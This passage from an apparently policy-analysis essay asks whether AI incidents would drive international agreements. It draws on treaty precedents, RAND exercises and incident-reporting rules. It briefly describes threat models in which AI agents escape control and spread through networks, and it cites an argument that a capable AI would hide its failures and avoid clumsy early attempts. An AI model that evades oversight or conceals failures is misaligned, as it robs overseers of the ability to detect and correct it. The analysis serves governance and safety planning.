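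Adding the ozone hole as a success and the financial crisis as a failure gives 5/17, or 29 percent. Counting both as successes gives 6/17, or 35 percent. Neither changes the estimate much, and both figures are probably too high, since people cite these two cases because they worked. A fairer sample would include problems that governments have handled badly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, but warns that action on climate change is still difficult even though scientists largely agree about its cause.

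### The debate over warning shots

Wilkinson and colleagues, at the London think tank Chatham House, argue that a crisis may be the only opening for binding rules on AI, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies with a treaty and China will not let outsiders inspect its models. They recommend that governments draft treaties now, settle the main duties, and divide the drafts into modules so that negotiators can choose the parts that suit the crisis. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a family of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. An American draft had been ready for years before enough governments would accept it.

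No disaster preceded the Kigali Amendment, so it supports drafting early but not waiting for a crisis. The EU also passed its AI Act without an AI disaster, and the United States and China agreed to hold their AI dialogue two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Wilkinson and colleagues are most convincing about the hardest goal, binding limits on American and Chinese developers. Governments have not achieved such limits in calm times, but no crisis has produced them yet either.

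The newsletter study is more pessimistic about AI because most of its five conditions are missing. This is still largely true in December 2026, but less so than before. The cause of the July attack was clear within days because OpenAI disclosed it, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for incidents. But the UN's new AI panel cannot draft a treaty, and the attack did little harm abroad.

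The study also omits a condition that the CrowdStrike outage made clear, which is whether governments need something from one another that a company cannot supply by itself. The other five conditions matter much more when governments have such a need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a useful warning will come at all. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they reason that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive would probably come from a weaker system, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, for example, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

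The supplement's main precedent is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had long warned about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and many people thought the pandemic might have begun in a laboratory, but governments did not ban the riskiest experiments. The supplement also cites the September 2001 attacks, which American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used as an opportunity to do so. It concludes that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had already prepared for a ban.

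The events of 2026 only partly support this view. The supplement's 2025 complaint that people had mostly shrugged at the warning signs no longer held after July. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations. But most of these actions concern how companies test, secure and report on their systems, not whether they should build more powerful ones. Dempsey also cites an account that puts the number of similar incidents in the tens of thousands, and people may get used to such incidents if they hear of them often enough. The claim that a clear warning may never come is harder to assess, since no earlier technology could decide to hide its failures.

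A fourth group thinks countries don't need a disaster before they cooperate on AI. They say politicians have usually been able to wait for an accident before acting because it endangered other people, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too. Once politicians understood this, they would treat AI like the threat of war. The group's main example is the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood early.

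The nuclear record only partly supports the idea that states can cooperate without a disaster first. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on how. Their first direct hotline and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. The 1959 treaty that banned military bases in Antarctica and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit are better examples, because no disaster preceded either. However, these treaties mostly restricted activities that states had not yet begun, whereas the United States and China have already spent heavily on AI.

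### Three scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed two of the scenarios below in exercises where participants advise the US president. The third resembles several of the cyberattacks in the first table.

| | AI agents disable power grids in several countries | Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | A state secretly attacks another using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in several countries | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, by accident |
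| Clear cause | Not at first | The disease, but perhaps never AI's part in it | Denied |
| Standing agency | None | WHO | None |
| Text ready | Only national reporting rules | Health Regulations and an unfinished treaty | Voluntary UN norms |
| Rivals' interests aligned | Yes, if nobody controls the agents | Partly | No |
| Likeliest response | Defences at home, then perhaps a narrow agreement on warnings | Stronger health rules, few AI rules | Sanctions, retaliation and faster rivalry |

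*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which the United States suffers a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week into the scenario, participants learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide. Participants wanted very different, sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a runaway AI. The most dangerous period may therefore come before anyone knows the cause, when a government could retaliate against the wrong country. Everyone in the exercise played an American official, so it cannot show how other governments would react.

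Once the cause was known, this scenario would be the closest to Chernobyl. Every affected government would need others to share data and shut down copies of the agents running on their territory. Unlike in the CrowdStrike incident, a company could not fix the problem alone. Governments would first act at home by disconnecting equipment and restricting AI agents in power networks. A binding duty to warn other governments would be a realistic next step, though without a standing agency the chance of agreeing one is probably below half. A treaty on compensation would be much harder, since states took more than a decade to revise the nuclear liability rules after Chernobyl.

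*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed the threat, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

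After a pandemic started with AI's help, the WHO would have a better starting point than any international body after a grid failure, because 196 parties must already report dangerous outbreaks to it. The pandemic could also revive the unfinished pandemic treaty. But the reforms would likely concern viruses and vaccines more than AI, because AI's role might be impossible to prove. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and the people responsible for the new pandemic might have used a downloaded model that leaves no records with any company. The United States has left the WHO and rejected the 2024 amendments to its health regulations. Governments that feared similar weapons might expand their own secret research, which would make accidents more likely.

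**A covert attack.** Five of the incidents in the first table were attacks that governments or the press blamed on other states: Estonia, Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds. None led to a binding multilateral agreement, which gives an estimated 1/7 chance that a covert AI attack would. The accused government would deny responsibility, and the victims would respond with accusations, sanctions and stronger defences. They would probably also develop their own AI for attacks, much as Iran seems to have done with cyber weapons after Stuxnet. Governments might still agree on a narrow promise, like the one the United States and China made about commercial hacking in 2015, if one side had enough leverage.

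Rivalry could speed up after any of the three scenarios. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build human-level AI, predicts that a warning shot alone would change little and could even speed up the race. A simplified example shows why. Suppose American officials think an American system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one a 20 percent chance. If a catastrophe would do harm *D*, the expected harm is 0.1*D* if the United States goes first and 0.2*D* if China does, so going first looks better by 0.1*D*. If a disaster then convinces the officials that *D* is twice as large, that advantage doubles. If they think both systems are equally risky, *D* cancels out and the disaster doesn't affect the comparison.

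The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and the example compares only leading with following. An agreement under which both sides stop would change the calculation, as would the laws the paper recommends, which would make companies pay for the harm they cause. But the basic problem is realistic, since each side can easily believe it is the more careful one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from another RAND exercise, in which participants who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

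### What preparation could change

Three proposals recur: duties to report incidents, agreed thresholds for reporting, and a shared investigator. All three would make the missing conditions in the table more likely, and governments could work on them before any disaster.

**Duties to report.** Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes. EU law is broader than American state laws. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the July attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but Californian officials said that it fell below their state's threshold. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that the EU rules covered the attack but warns that they may not cover future ones.

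Rules in different jurisdictions already have a good deal in common. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious security breach. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California allows 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. China's guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and its national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

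None of these rules requires governments to tell each other anything. But officials could combine them into voluntary guidelines for warning other countries, as the IAEA's experts did for nuclear accidents in 1985. The new US-China channel, which has no published definition of an incident, would be a natural place to do this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Even a short agreed list of what counts as an incident would help, since officials who have never discussed the question will find it hard to start during an incident.

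If the threshold for an international response is too high, it misses the incidents that matter most. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs such a response and applies them to ten real or adapted incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for neither.

Research has found that current laws often apply only after harm occurs. Under California's law, for example, the theft of a powerful model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, although the developer may never see what the thieves do with it. A breach that caused psychological harm among ten thousand users would also fall below the law's high thresholds for casualties and damage.

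Gomez and colleagues prefer rules like those of the WHO, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Their list of triggers that need no proof of harm includes help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model and a developer's loss of control over a model. On a plain reading, the July attack would count as a loss of control. They also want related incidents counted together, as EU rules already require for computer failures at financial firms. Those rules set thresholds that officials can check, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or effects in at least two EU countries.

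The test warrants caution because the same people wrote the criteria and graded the incidents, it covered only ten cases, and one of the three discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The triggers could also produce too many reports, making a serious one easier to overlook. But the approach would suit an AI incident better than waiting for casualties, especially if agents can spread faster than officials can count the damage.

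Automatic consequences might be worth copying too. Under the post-2008 financial rules, a bank whose score passes a set level must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision. An AI agreement could oblige a developer to pause a model after a defined failure. Governments would have to accept this rule before they knew whose company it would affect, which is easier than agreeing on a pause after a failure.

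Countries could investigate AI incidents together, as they do aviation accidents. According to GovAI, EU rules require no independent investigation of an AI incident, and companies' voluntary investigations of recent ones left important questions unanswered. International aviation rules require countries to investigate serious near misses as well as crashes, in order to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The country where an aircraft crashes usually leads the investigation, and the countries of its manufacturer and operator can take part. After an AI incident, the country that suffered the harm could lead, with investigators from the developer's country taking part.

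Wilkinson and colleagues would start with teams drawn from allied governments' AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with leading companies. These teams could work quickly, but China would have little reason to trust an investigation run by American allies. A team that included Chinese and American experts would be slower to set up but more useful in the power grid scenario, where the greatest danger is one side mistakenly blaming the other.

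The proposed duties to report and thresholds would help most in the first scenario, and would help a good deal in the second if they covered requests for help with dangerous pathogens. They would help little against a covert attack, because the attacker would not report itself. An investigator would need access to company records, and a government could refuse it, much as China did not give the WHO's advisers the data they needed on the origin of COVID-19.
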